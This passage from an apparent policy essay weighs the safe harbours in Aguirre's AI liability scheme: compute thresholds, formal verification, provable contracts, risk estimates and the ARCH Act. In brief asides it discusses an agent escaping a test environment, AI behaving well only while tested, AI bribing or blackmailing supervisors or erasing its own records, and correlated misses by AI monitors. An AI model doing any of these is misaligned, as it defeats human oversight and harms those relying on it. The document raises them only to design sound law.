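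Scherer would exempt tests in closed environments from strict liability. The Hugging Face attack shows why such an exemption should protect the developer only while the system stays inside the test environment. If the system gets out, the people it harms are in the same position as the victims of any other autonomous system.

The tests would also be evidence about the product. A developer that had already run the model as an agent would have shown that it could act, and would probably still have the scaffolding, which would nearly settle the conversion test. A safety case for a passive system should therefore list every setup in which the model has run, including its tools and permissions. Some developers might respond by not testing their models as agents at all, so the agency should run the conversion test itself even when the list includes no agent setups.

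## Guaranteed safety by proof or by risk analysis

An agent that is autonomous, general and highly capable doesn't qualify for the safe harbours for weak, narrow or passive systems. Unless it stays below the compute threshold, its developer can return to the fault rule only by guaranteeing that it is "safe, secure, and controllable". Keep the Future Human accepts this guarantee if the system is "provably safe" or if a risk analysis shows "a negligible level of expected harm".

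A proof rules out an outcome entirely, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. A risk analysis estimates how often the outcome will happen and how much damage it would do. Aguirre doesn't specify which outcomes a proof must rule out, or how much expected harm counts as negligible. His tiers for later regulation require developers to keep the risk of major harm "below authorized levels", but he doesn't give a number for those levels.

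### Specification, world model and verifier

Nobody can prove that an AI system is safe without first defining "safe" and describing what the system can affect. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore divide the job into three parts:

1. The safety specification defines in mathematical terms which outcomes are acceptable. For a self-driving car, it might include a rule about the distance to pedestrians.
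2. The world model describes what would happen as a result of each thing the system might do. A car's software only outputs numbers for steering and braking, so engineers need a model of roads and people to work out whether those numbers lead to a collision.
3. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. It also produces a certificate that other people can check.

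Each part can be weak or strong. The table gives a low and a high example from the scales that Dalrymple and colleagues propose.

| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | People judge the system by intuition | Hand-written formal rules that cover safety comprehensively |
| World model | A simulator that learned from data and that nobody can inspect | A model of causes and effects that experts have fully audited |
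| Verifier | Improvised tests | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |

Dalrymple and colleagues think that only the top three of their eleven levels of verifier give a strong guarantee. The lowest of the three searches possible inputs and can calculate how much it has left unchecked. Hiring people to attack a model and recording what they find is useful, but it provides much less assurance.

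The verifier can check each proposed action before the action takes effect, so verification doesn't require an understanding of how the AI works. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending this to most of the infrastructure that a dangerous AI could use. To stop a terrorist from making and spreading a virus, for example, computer chips would not run uncertified programs, and DNA synthesisers and drones would not work without a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the most powerful deployed systems would generally not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover how to do a task and then rewrite the method as ordinary code, with a proof attached.

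### A pump with a proved dose limit

Suppose a hospital lets an AI model control an infusion pump, which pushes a drug into a patient's vein. More than 10 milligrams in an hour would be dangerous. The drug contains 1 milligram per millilitre, and each step of the pump's motor delivers 0.01 millilitres, so the limit is 1,000 steps in any 60 minutes.

Engineers put a small program between the AI and the motor. Before each step, the program counts the steps of the last 60 minutes, and it refuses the new one if the count has reached 1,000. The proof is short:

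- At the start, the count is zero.
- The program allows a step only if the count is 999 or less, so a step can never take the count above 1,000.
- Between steps, the count can only fall, as old steps pass out of the 60 minutes.

The count therefore never exceeds 1,000, whatever the AI requests. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI behaves, so the limit would still hold if the hospital replaced the model with a newer one or a hacker took it over.

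But if a nurse attaches a bag of the drug at five times the usual strength, the patient could receive 50 milligrams in an hour even if the proof has no errors. The patient might also be getting the same drug from a second pump. A power cut could erase the count, or a broken clamp could let the drug flow while the motor is stopped. The world model left out all of these possibilities. The specification has a gap too, because a pump that never moves would meet the limit while giving the patient no treatment.

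Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this kind of doubt. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each period, a property that engineers have proved will hold for n periods with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>

If ε is one in 100,000 per hour and the pump runs for a year, this comes to 0.99999<sup>8,760</sup>, or about 91.6%. So even with a flawless proof, the guarantee has up to an 8.4% chance of failing.

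The proof is still valuable because it leaves a short list of things that could cause an overdose. The hospital can deal with many of them by scanning the barcode on each bag or adding a backup battery, and after an accident the patient's lawyers would know which assumptions to investigate. But a statute that sheltered every "provably safe" system would shelter this pump even if nobody had considered the risk of using the wrong bag. The statute should combine Aguirre's two routes by requiring the developer to prove the property and then estimate the risk that the proof's assumptions are false.

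The same approach suggests when the safe harbour should end. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a running system for signs that the world model is wrong, and switching to a trustworthy backup if they appear. If the pump's sensors detected the wrong drug strength and the maker had programmed the software to continue anyway, the proof would no longer be a reason to treat the maker leniently.

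### Can anyone specify harm?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make its onboard software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

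Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that to predict precisely whether a new virus would harm people, scientists would have to simulate the virus inside a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that nobody proposed this, because Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain known pathogens. That is a fair defence of the narrower idea, although a machine that only checks a list could still make a pathogen that isn't on it. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit, and Dickson's objection does apply to that proposal.

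Proving that a program can withstand attacks is also much easier than proving that it can't attack anything else, because the second proof requires a model of every system the program could reach, including flaws that nobody has found yet. Lawsuits over autonomous agents will mostly concern harm to other systems. Engineers can avoid modelling those systems by proving that an agent can't reach the outside world, and such a proof might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But customers want agents that can send messages and buy things, which an isolated agent can't do.

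The maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used software testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model has far too many parameters for today's verification tools. Adding a world model doesn't solve the problem, because somebody must then show that the world model is accurate. The speaker would rather spend the time asking which harms are likely and what would prevent them.

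Dalrymple and colleagues make several replies to the charge that the world is too complex to model:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weaker guarantee and not a false one.
- An AI that could reliably carry out a complicated plan to harm humanity would itself need to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

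The last reply is the most persuasive for a safe harbour, because an agency can challenge an assumption only if the developer has written it down. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because a developer seeking a guarantee needs a model that covers every plan, while an attacker needs to predict the results of only one. An AI's knowledge of the world may also be stored in its parameters in a form that no auditor can examine.

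People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a world model that allows for a range of human behaviour and requiring the system to be safe across that range. This works for a car that must avoid pedestrians, because there is a limit to how fast pedestrians can move, but it works badly for a chatbot, because somebody could misuse almost any useful answer. A developer could replace "harm" with something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, but a capable system might then find ways to reduce complaints without reducing harm.

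Another objection is mathematical. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that safety, trust and AGI are incompatible under strict definitions of all three. But they define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and AGI as a system that always matches or exceeds human ability. A safe harbour needs neither condition, so it could cover a system that sometimes gets a fact wrong, or one that refuses tasks a person could do.

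### Proofs have become cheap

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro said the two really hard steps were writing code that meets a specification and proving that it does. The standard example of a verified program was seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of code and took experts years. AI has since made both steps far easier. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that proofs suit language models well because a small, very reliable program checks each proof and rejects the bad ones, so a model that writes nonsense can try again.

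By late 2026, AI was producing proofs on a scale that no team of people could match:

- An Anthropic model took 11 days to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer could check. SiliconANGLE reports that several dozen agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way.
- Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes security proofs for 123 widely used software libraries. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof and found hundreds of bugs that earlier tests had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report.
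- Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe how Google DeepMind's agents proved important security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal.

The Signal proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but they depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which describe the processor and the properties to prove. At 100 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 260 hours to read the trusted lines and more than 30 working years to read the rest. A program checks the proofs, so nobody has to read the rest, but it can't check whether the 26,000 lines describe the right properties.

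Anthropic's proofs have limits of the same kind. They show that a program will not crash or misuse memory when it starts from one of 239 specified entry points with an input smaller than 64 megabytes, in a simplified model of the computer (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). A program that reliably gave the wrong answer could pass. Claude could work on this scale partly because the libraries already had tests that it could turn into specifications, and nobody has a comparable collection of tests for "does not harm the public".

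AI can write specifications too, but much less reliably. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of a deliberately false statement that if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51 (the right answer is 45). An AI tool that translated the statement into formal language added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. A developer could make the same mistake by proving that its agent is harmless to every customer who meets a condition that no customer meets.

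Such mistakes are common. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements were in valid form, but only 60.5% captured what the original meant. In another, AI judges missed a quarter of the bad specifications. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in presenting specifications as difficult, but these figures come from academic research. An agency should therefore have people review the specification rather than rely on a second AI to check the first.

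The software proofs above all concern ordinary programs, not the behaviour of a large language model. They make it more likely that a developer could prove that the software around an agent enforces a spending limit, for example, or keeps the agent inside a test environment. Researchers are also trying to build AI systems whose internal models of the world can be formally analysed, as *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes, but this is still a research plan.

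### What ARIA's programme has achieved

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding work on these ideas in mid-2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed, was meant to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

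The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved so much faster than expected that training specialised AI for the purpose no longer made sense. ARIA cancelled that part and moved its £18 million to tools that any AI can use to write and check proofs. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in the May 2026 version of its plan that early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). The programme now concentrates on protecting society from attack, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for systems such as power grids and air traffic control.

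There is good evidence that this narrower goal is achievable. An earlier American military programme put verified software on real machines, including a helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers. But Ammann's plan reports no case of a frontier AI system working under a mathematical guarantee, and the programme it describes is due to end in late 2027. A developer seeking to qualify for the safe harbour by proof would therefore have no finished example to copy.

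Ammann also points out that anyone who receives a proof needs a good reason to believe that it describes the system in question and not a different one. Dickson makes the same point about a DNA synthesiser, whose buyer can't see whether the wiring matches the proof, and about a chatbot that customers reach only over the internet. Any agency would face this problem, so it would have to inspect the running system, and inspect it again whenever the developer changed it.

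### Contracts that enforce themselves

Steve Omohundro believes proof should do more than provide an exception to liability. In *Regulating AGI*, he argues that liability will stop working once AI reaches human level. A lawsuit needs a defendant, but such systems could break into computers and erase the records of what they had done. People have also downloaded Meta's open Llama models more than a billion times, and anyone can modify a copy at home. If nobody can trace a harmful system to its maker, the maker has little reason to fear a lawsuit.

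Omohundro would rely instead on provable contracts. People would write the rules in a formal language in advance, because human supervisors would be too slow to approve each action and the AI might bribe or blackmail them. The AI would submit each proposed action with a proof that the action obeys the rules, and software on secure hardware would carry it out only if the proof is correct. The part that everyone has to trust could be very small. A proof checker for one widely used system is 708 lines long.

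Suppose a company's purchasing agent may spend at most $5,000 a day, and only with approved suppliers. A provable contract would block a $6,000 payment before anyone lost money, whereas a lawsuit could only recover the money years later. But the contract would allow the agent to order $5,000 of useless goods every day. It also would not stop the agent from sending a dishonest email, unless the rules covered emails and someone had found a way to define dishonesty. Omohundro claims only that contracts can enforce rules that people can state precisely.

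The argument about tracing does not apply to every harmful agent, because some have an identifiable owner, as investigators showed after the Hugging Face attack. The argument is strong for anonymous copies of open models, but there it counts against fault-based liability as much as against strict liability. Provable contracts have a similar weakness, because they bind an AI only where the owners of banks, laboratories and computers have installed them. A copy running on somebody's own hardware could still attack any older system that lacks them.

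Contracts therefore seem more useful as an addition to liability than as a replacement. Strict liability would give developers a reason to install them, and victims could still sue over harms the rules did not cover. Omohundro accepts that such contracts would have to work alongside the legal system.

### Adding up the expected harm

The other way to qualify is by risk analysis. The analyst lists everything that could go wrong, then multiplies the probability of each scenario by the harm it would do and adds up the results:

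expected harm = p<sub>1</sub>h<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>h<sub>2</sub> + p<sub>3</sub>h<sub>3</sub> + …

Here is an invented example for an office agent, counting all its copies together:

| Scenario | Chance per year | Harm | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| It deletes a customer's records | 20% | $1 million | $200,000 |
| Criminals use it to rob a bank | 0.1% | $100 million | $100,000 |
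| It disables a regional power grid | 0.001% | $50 billion | $500,000 |
| Total | | | $800,000 |

The least likely scenario contributes more than half of the total and has the least evidence behind it. If its true probability were ten times higher, the total would be $5.3 million. A scenario the analyst hadn't thought of would add nothing to the total.

Whether $800,000 is negligible depends on the comparison. Spread over a million users, it is 80 cents each, but a developer could make almost any total look small by dividing it among enough users. The law should set a limit for all copies together, since the public bears the total harm. It could allow a higher limit for a system with large public benefits, but then the agency would have to measure those benefits too.

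If the analysis is right, the safe harbour would save the developer at most about $800,000 a year in damages, plus legal costs, which may not be worth the trouble of a long safety case. A developer that fights hard for approval may believe the expected harm is much larger than its analysis shows. The agency could test this by asking what an insurer would charge for full cover. A quote of $50 million wouldn't prove the analysis wrong, because insurers also charge for uncertainty, but the developer should have to explain the difference.

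### What a clean test record shows

Developers could try to replace guesses about probability with tests. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≈ e<sup>−pn</sup>

If a system's true failure rate were higher than about 3/n, it would get through n trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore say that n clean trials put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Three hundred clean trials give a limit of 1%, and three million give a limit of one in a million.

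A popular system might handle a billion requests, so a limit of one failure in a million would still allow 1,000 failures. That limit is even less reassuring when a single failure could be catastrophic. If one failure could do $20 billion of harm, three million trials without a failure show only that the expected harm is below $20,000 per use. The true figure may be far lower, but these trials can't establish that.

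Dalrymple and colleagues write that after a million safe miles, a self-driving car's failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. That "probably" is weak, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. Reaching 95% confidence would take three million miles without a failure.

A developer could also repeat the tests until the system passed by chance. A system at the 3/n limit has a 5% chance of passing each series, so a developer that ran the series 14 times would be more likely than not to get at least one pass. The agency should require developers to register each series before it starts and to report all the results.

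Even honestly reported test results depend on assumptions that often fail for AI. The trials may not be independent. A million test questions that are slight variations on a thousand provide much less evidence than a million different ones. Conditions can also change after the test. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, and a powerful AI changes the world it works in. A system that recognised it was being tested could behave well until the tests were over.

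Adversaries cause the most trouble, because they don't choose inputs at random. Suppose one prompt in a billion makes a model reveal something dangerous. Three million random prompts would have about a 0.3% chance of including one. But once a hacker finds and publishes such a prompt, anyone can use it to make the model fail every time. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

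Testers can strengthen the evidence by searching for failures as an attacker would, or by varying the conditions in a simulation. Engineers also use fault trees to calculate the risk of a whole system from the failure rates of its parts. If two monitors each miss one dangerous action in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same action only once in a million. But two monitors built on the same language model may tend to miss the same actions. If the second misses 10% of the actions that the first misses, one in 10,000 will get past both, which is a hundred times as many.

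### Numerical limits on risk

Other industries have limits on failure rates that are far too low to confirm by testing. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer would have to fly three billion hours without such a failure to show this by testing alone, which would take one aircraft about 340,000 years. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Engineers in both industries estimate the risk from what they know about the parts and how they fail together.

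According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory eventually brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. AI developers have no such theory yet. An engineer can measure how often a valve sticks, but nobody knows how often a language model will form a harmful plan in a new situation.

No comparable limit exists for AI. The levels Anthropic introduced for its own models describe dangerous abilities, not probabilities. Bengio gives a formula for limiting the chance of training a dangerous Predictor, but nobody has measured its main quantities. Ammann suggests a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, but doesn't say what the limit should be. In November 2026, the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in AI regulation in *Guardrails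 for growth*, starting with "Define the harms and acceptable risks".

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark proposes making it illegal to build AGI without at least a quantitative safety bound, just as it is illegal to sell a medicine without one. Aguirre's liability scheme is more permissive, because it would let a developer that can't provide a bound proceed under strict liability.

To define "negligible", a legislature could set a separate limit for each size of disaster, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. The figures below are only illustrative, and keep the expected harm at each threshold at $100,000 a year.

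| Harm from all copies together | Highest acceptable chance per year |
|---|---|
| $10 million or more | 1 in 100 |
| $1 billion or more | 1 in 10,000 |
| $100 billion or more | 1 in 1 million |

A developer could support its estimate for the first row with accident records from many customers, and perhaps its estimate for the second with a fault tree. For the third, it would need to prove that the system can't reach anything valuable enough to cause such a loss, or rely on expert opinion. If an agency accepted opinion alone, developers could qualify for the safe harbour by hiring optimistic experts. An agency that required more than opinion would probably have to reject most general agents that can act freely on the internet.

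## Systems that meet one condition and fail the others

A developer that can't guarantee its agent's safety can still qualify for a safe harbour by meeting any one of the other four conditions. Keep the Future Human joins weak, narrow and passive with "and/or", so a system can meet more than one of them but doesn't have to. Aguirre says safe harbours would be "even easier to claim" for systems that meet two of these three conditions. Presumably their safety cases could be shorter, since the liability rule would be the same.

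Written as a formula, the scheme is:

strict liability = (autonomous AND general AND capable) AND NOT (small OR guaranteed safe)

A system that is weak, narrow or passive lacks one of the three properties in the first bracket, so its developer would not be strictly liable even without a safe harbour. This assumes that the agency judges weakness by every foreseeable use, not only the intended one. For these developers, approval mainly provides certainty before anyone sues. Only small systems and guaranteed safe ones can have all three properties and still escape strict liability.

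### Six systems and five tests

The table assumes thresholds of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second, and Aguirre's way of counting.

| System | Little compute | Weak | Narrow | Passive | Guaranteed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Self-driving car | Probably | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| Capable chatbot without tools | Unclear | No | No | Probably not | No |
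| 2026 coding agent | Unclear | No | No | No | No |
| Cheaply trained open-weight agent | Probably | No | No | No | No |
| Expert virology model | Yes | No | Probably | Yes | No |

The doubtful entries have different causes:

- Predictor, guaranteed safe: a wrong protein shape injures nobody directly, but a risk analysis would also have to cover poisons that somebody might design with a right one.
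- Car, compute: driving software is probably much smaller than a frontier language model, but its maker may have used large models to label video, and Aguirre's count adds their training.
- Car, weakness: the same car might drive better than a professional on a dry motorway and worse in snow.
- Chatbot and coding agent, compute: in the reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that several of Anthropic's Opus models used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but Aguirre's count could put them over the line.
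- Chatbot, passivity: a customer could probably turn it into an agent with free scaffolding.
- Cheap agent, compute: its developer may have trained it on a larger model's answers.
- Virology model, narrowness: it qualifies if its developer built it from biological data alone, but not if it is a general language model with extra training.

The predictor and the virology model get nearly the same results on the first four tests, which measure size, skill, breadth and independence but not how much harm a particular skill can do.

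The coding agent and the low-compute agent are both autonomous, general and capable, and differ only in compute. The low-compute agent's developer can avoid strict liability by submitting an estimate of the agent's compute, without a safety case and regardless of what the agent can do.

### How capable a cheap agent can be

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3. According to the Chinese news report *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026), the model worked by itself for 48 hours to design and check a prototype chip. It also matched Claude Fable 5 at speeding up software for graphics chips.

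Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters for each token. Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it trained the model on, as 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* points out, but the usual formula gives the number that would reach the threshold:

10<sup>26</sup> / (6 × 1.04 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup>

That is 160 trillion tokens, four times the number in the compute section's worked example. Moonshot probably used fewer. 腾讯科技 believes the company had several thousand chips of the H100's generation, and 5,000 H100s would take about 230 days at full speed to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the law applied the limit on operation to whoever runs the model, Moonshot could probably claim the safe harbour. A company attacked with Kimi K3 would then have to prove that Moonshot had been careless.

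The Decoder reports that an independent British test found Kimi K3's hacking skills far behind those of frontier models. Its mathematics also lagged, and both gaps could suggest that it learned from a stronger model's answers. If so, Aguirre's count would include the compute used to train the stronger model, which might put Kimi K3 above the compute threshold. But this evidence is circumstantial, and a developer that had copied a rival's model without permission would be unlikely to mention it in its compute estimate.

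The hacking result also supports the exemption, since a cheap agent may be less dangerous than its coding scores suggest. But the delay is short. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December. If the lag were the same for the time horizons that Kinniment and colleagues measured, the best open model would have a horizon of about 15 hours instead of 27.

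### The same systems under regulation

The regulation that Aguirre wants to follow the liability scheme has five risk tiers. The last column places the six systems in them.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing | None of the six |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use | Protein predictor, virology model |
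| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case that limits the risk of major harm, and independent audits | Car that drives as well as an expert, chatbot if passive |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees the limit and covers security, control, human values and misuse, plus an off switch nobody can remove | Coding agent, cheap agent |
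| RT-4 | Above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP or 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second | Prohibited | Prohibited | None of the six |

A system can be in a safe harbour and still need approval. The expert car is narrow, so its maker is liable only for carelessness, but it is strong in autonomy and intelligence, so the maker must register it and get a safety case approved. The safety case for the safe harbour would have to show that the car can only drive, while the one for RT-2 would have to show that it seldom causes serious harm. US courts often treat breaking a safety law as carelessness, so a maker that skipped the audit would also be easier to sue.

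The low-compute agent has no exemption here, because compute matters only in the top tier. Its developer would need approval before training and an off switch that nobody could remove. Anyone can edit a downloaded copy, so an open-weight agent probably couldn't meet the off-switch requirement. The same agent would go from the milder liability rule to something close to a ban.

The gap may be temporary, because Aguirre expects some of the safe harbours to turn into lighter regulation, and the one for compute is not among them. But until regulation arrives, the low-compute agent is treated more leniently than any other system with all three properties.

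### Systems assembled from exempt parts

Suppose a company sells an office agent made of three models. One plans the work but only answers questions, another reads the screen, and the third moves the mouse and types. The planner looks passive and the other two are narrow, but with a short program connecting them, they can work for days without supervision, booking travel, writing software and moving money.

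The definition of passivity takes modest modification into account, so the planner is not passive if an engineer can connect the parts in a week. Aguirre's definition of narrowness does not mention modest modification, so the other two models would keep their safe harbours. That seems fair when the planner supplies most of the skill.

A harder case is a system in which no part has the skill. Suppose an expert answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and a weak model 70%. If 11 copies of the model vote and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 92% of the time. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. But a developer could use 11 different weak models instead.

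Counting compute for the whole product would exclude some combinations of models from the safe harbour. Aguirre bases the safe harbour on Training Compute, which he defines for a single network. He defines a separate measure, Output Compute, for everything behind an answer, including the training of every network involved. Four models trained with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP each would all qualify, although together they took 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Output Compute would put a product combining them over the limit, but not a product made from four models trained with half as much compute each.

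California's vetoed bill SB 1047 also covered combinations, treating a copy of a covered model "combined with other software" as a derivative of that model (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). This rule applies only if one of the parts is already above the threshold, so an office agent built entirely from small models would not have been covered.

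### Designing to fall just inside a line

When many legal duties start at one size, firms tend to cluster just below it. Under French labour law, a firm with 50 workers must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative, and send the government detailed information on its staff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 workers, with a sharp drop from 49 to 50. The United States has no such bulge.

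They estimate that the rules cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. By keeping productive firms small and raising unemployment, the rules reduced welfare by the equivalent of 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Even a small cost can keep firms small. In one of their illustrations, the rules add 1% to the cost of each worker, plus a fixed charge of 7% of one worker's wage, and firms choose either to stop at 49 workers or to have at least 60.

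Firms near the threshold may also invent less. ITIF (2021), an American think tank, describes a study by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen of more than 150,000 French firms from 1994 to 2007. When their markets grew, firms just below the threshold had less reason to respond by inventing, because growth would bring the extra costs.

AI developers might react less than French employers did, because a works council costs money every year while a lawsuit may never come. But they can get under a compute line without making their product much worse. Pistillo and Villalobos list several methods. Aguirre's count already covers fine-tuning and training on another model's output, but two others would still work:

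- A developer can train a small model and then enlarge it, which saves 20–76% of the training compute. With 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, it could build a model that would otherwise have taken between 1.25 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 4.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>.
- It can let the model use more computation per answer, as the compute section explained. Using 100 to 1,000 times more usually saves about 99% of the training compute.

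The extra computation would be expensive for a company with millions of customers, but not for a criminal who needs a few good answers.

Some bunching just inside the limits would be welcome, because a developer that actually makes its agent narrower or unable to act has done what Aguirre wants. Bunching is harmful where a developer can change the measurement without reducing the danger, which is easiest with compute. Anthropic's models below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP are not good evidence that developers have begun doing this, since the company has asked for a lower threshold.

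### Possible repairs

A legislature could require two conditions for exemption instead of one. This alone would change little for weak, narrow or passive systems, which are outside the scheme anyway. To reach any of them, the legislature would also have to extend strict liability to systems with only two of the three properties. The self-driving car, one of Aguirre's examples of a safer product, would then lose its exemption unless its maker could also rely on compute. The virology model, the most worrying system in the table, would stay exempt because it is both narrow and passive.

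Requiring only small systems to meet a second condition would bring the low-compute agent under strict liability. But it would amount to abolishing the compute safe harbour, because a small system that is weak, narrow or passive would qualify without the compute test. Every small developer that wanted certainty would have to write a safety case.

Company size could be the second condition. Anthropic (2026) proposes regulating only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A safe harbour could use the same figures as upper limits, so that only a small model from a small company qualified. Start-ups would still avoid the paperwork, but their victims would have to prove carelessness against the companies least able to pay damages.

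The presumption suggested in the compute section, which a victim could rebut, would be cheaper. It would reduce certainty mainly for developers whose systems were close to having all three properties. It would also fit the view of Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who, IT之家 reports, wants regulators to consider what models can do as well as the size of each training run.

The separate rule for listed dangers, suggested in the section on narrow systems, would deal with the virology model. But makers of similar, harmless models, such as the washing-powder model, might have to test whether their models could design viruses. If 200 developers each spent $50,000 a year on these tests, they would spend $10 million in total. The rule would justify that expense if it cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion epidemic by 0.01 percentage points.

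If the safe harbour's conditions were applied to the assembled system, the main burden would fall on whoever sells the combination. Suppliers can't check every combination, because 20 narrow models can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Small companies that build products from other firms' models would bear the cost, and some couldn't pay a large award. Courts could also hold a supplier strictly liable if it helped design the combination. Making every supplier liable would leave the safe harbour worth very little to anyone who sells components.

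Liability could also rise gradually. Suppose that, without proof of fault, a developer paid for none of the harm at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, all of it at 10<sup>26</sup>, and a share in between that grew with the logarithm of the compute. If a model's expected harm were $40 million a year, its developer would save the whole $40 million by staying just under a fixed threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Under the gradual rule, reducing the compute from 10<sup>26</sup> to 9.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> would save only about $0.9 million, so developers would have little reason to train models just below 10<sup>26</sup>.

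A victim with a $1 million injury from a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would receive about $700,000 without proving fault, but would have to sue for negligence to get the rest. Every measurement would affect the size of an award, so parties would dispute the compute of every model in the range, not only those near a cutoff. Disputes over narrowness would be worse, because evaluators have not agreed on how to combine a system's scores into one number.

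## How bills and laws draw the same line

The legislative text closest to Aguirre's scheme is the AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act, or ARCH Act, a model bill that any US state could adopt. The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, published it in July 2026. The bill would declare the development, training and release of frontier AI models abnormally dangerous and make their developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It omits two of Aguirre's five safe harbours.

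### The ARCH Act clause by clause

| | Aguirre's scheme | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Exempts a system trained and run at least ten times below the caps | Exempts a developer that has never made a training run above a suggested 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| Weakness | Exempts systems below human experts at their intended tasks | Exempts models that could not cause catastrophic harm |
| Narrowness | Exempts systems built for a limited range of tasks | Exempts models that work in fewer than two cognitive domains, or that have a single task |
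| Passivity | Exempt | No exemption |
| Guaranteed safety | Exempt | No exemption |
| Harm covered | Any | Catastrophic only |
| Who pays | Those who build, provide or host the system | Frontier developers only |

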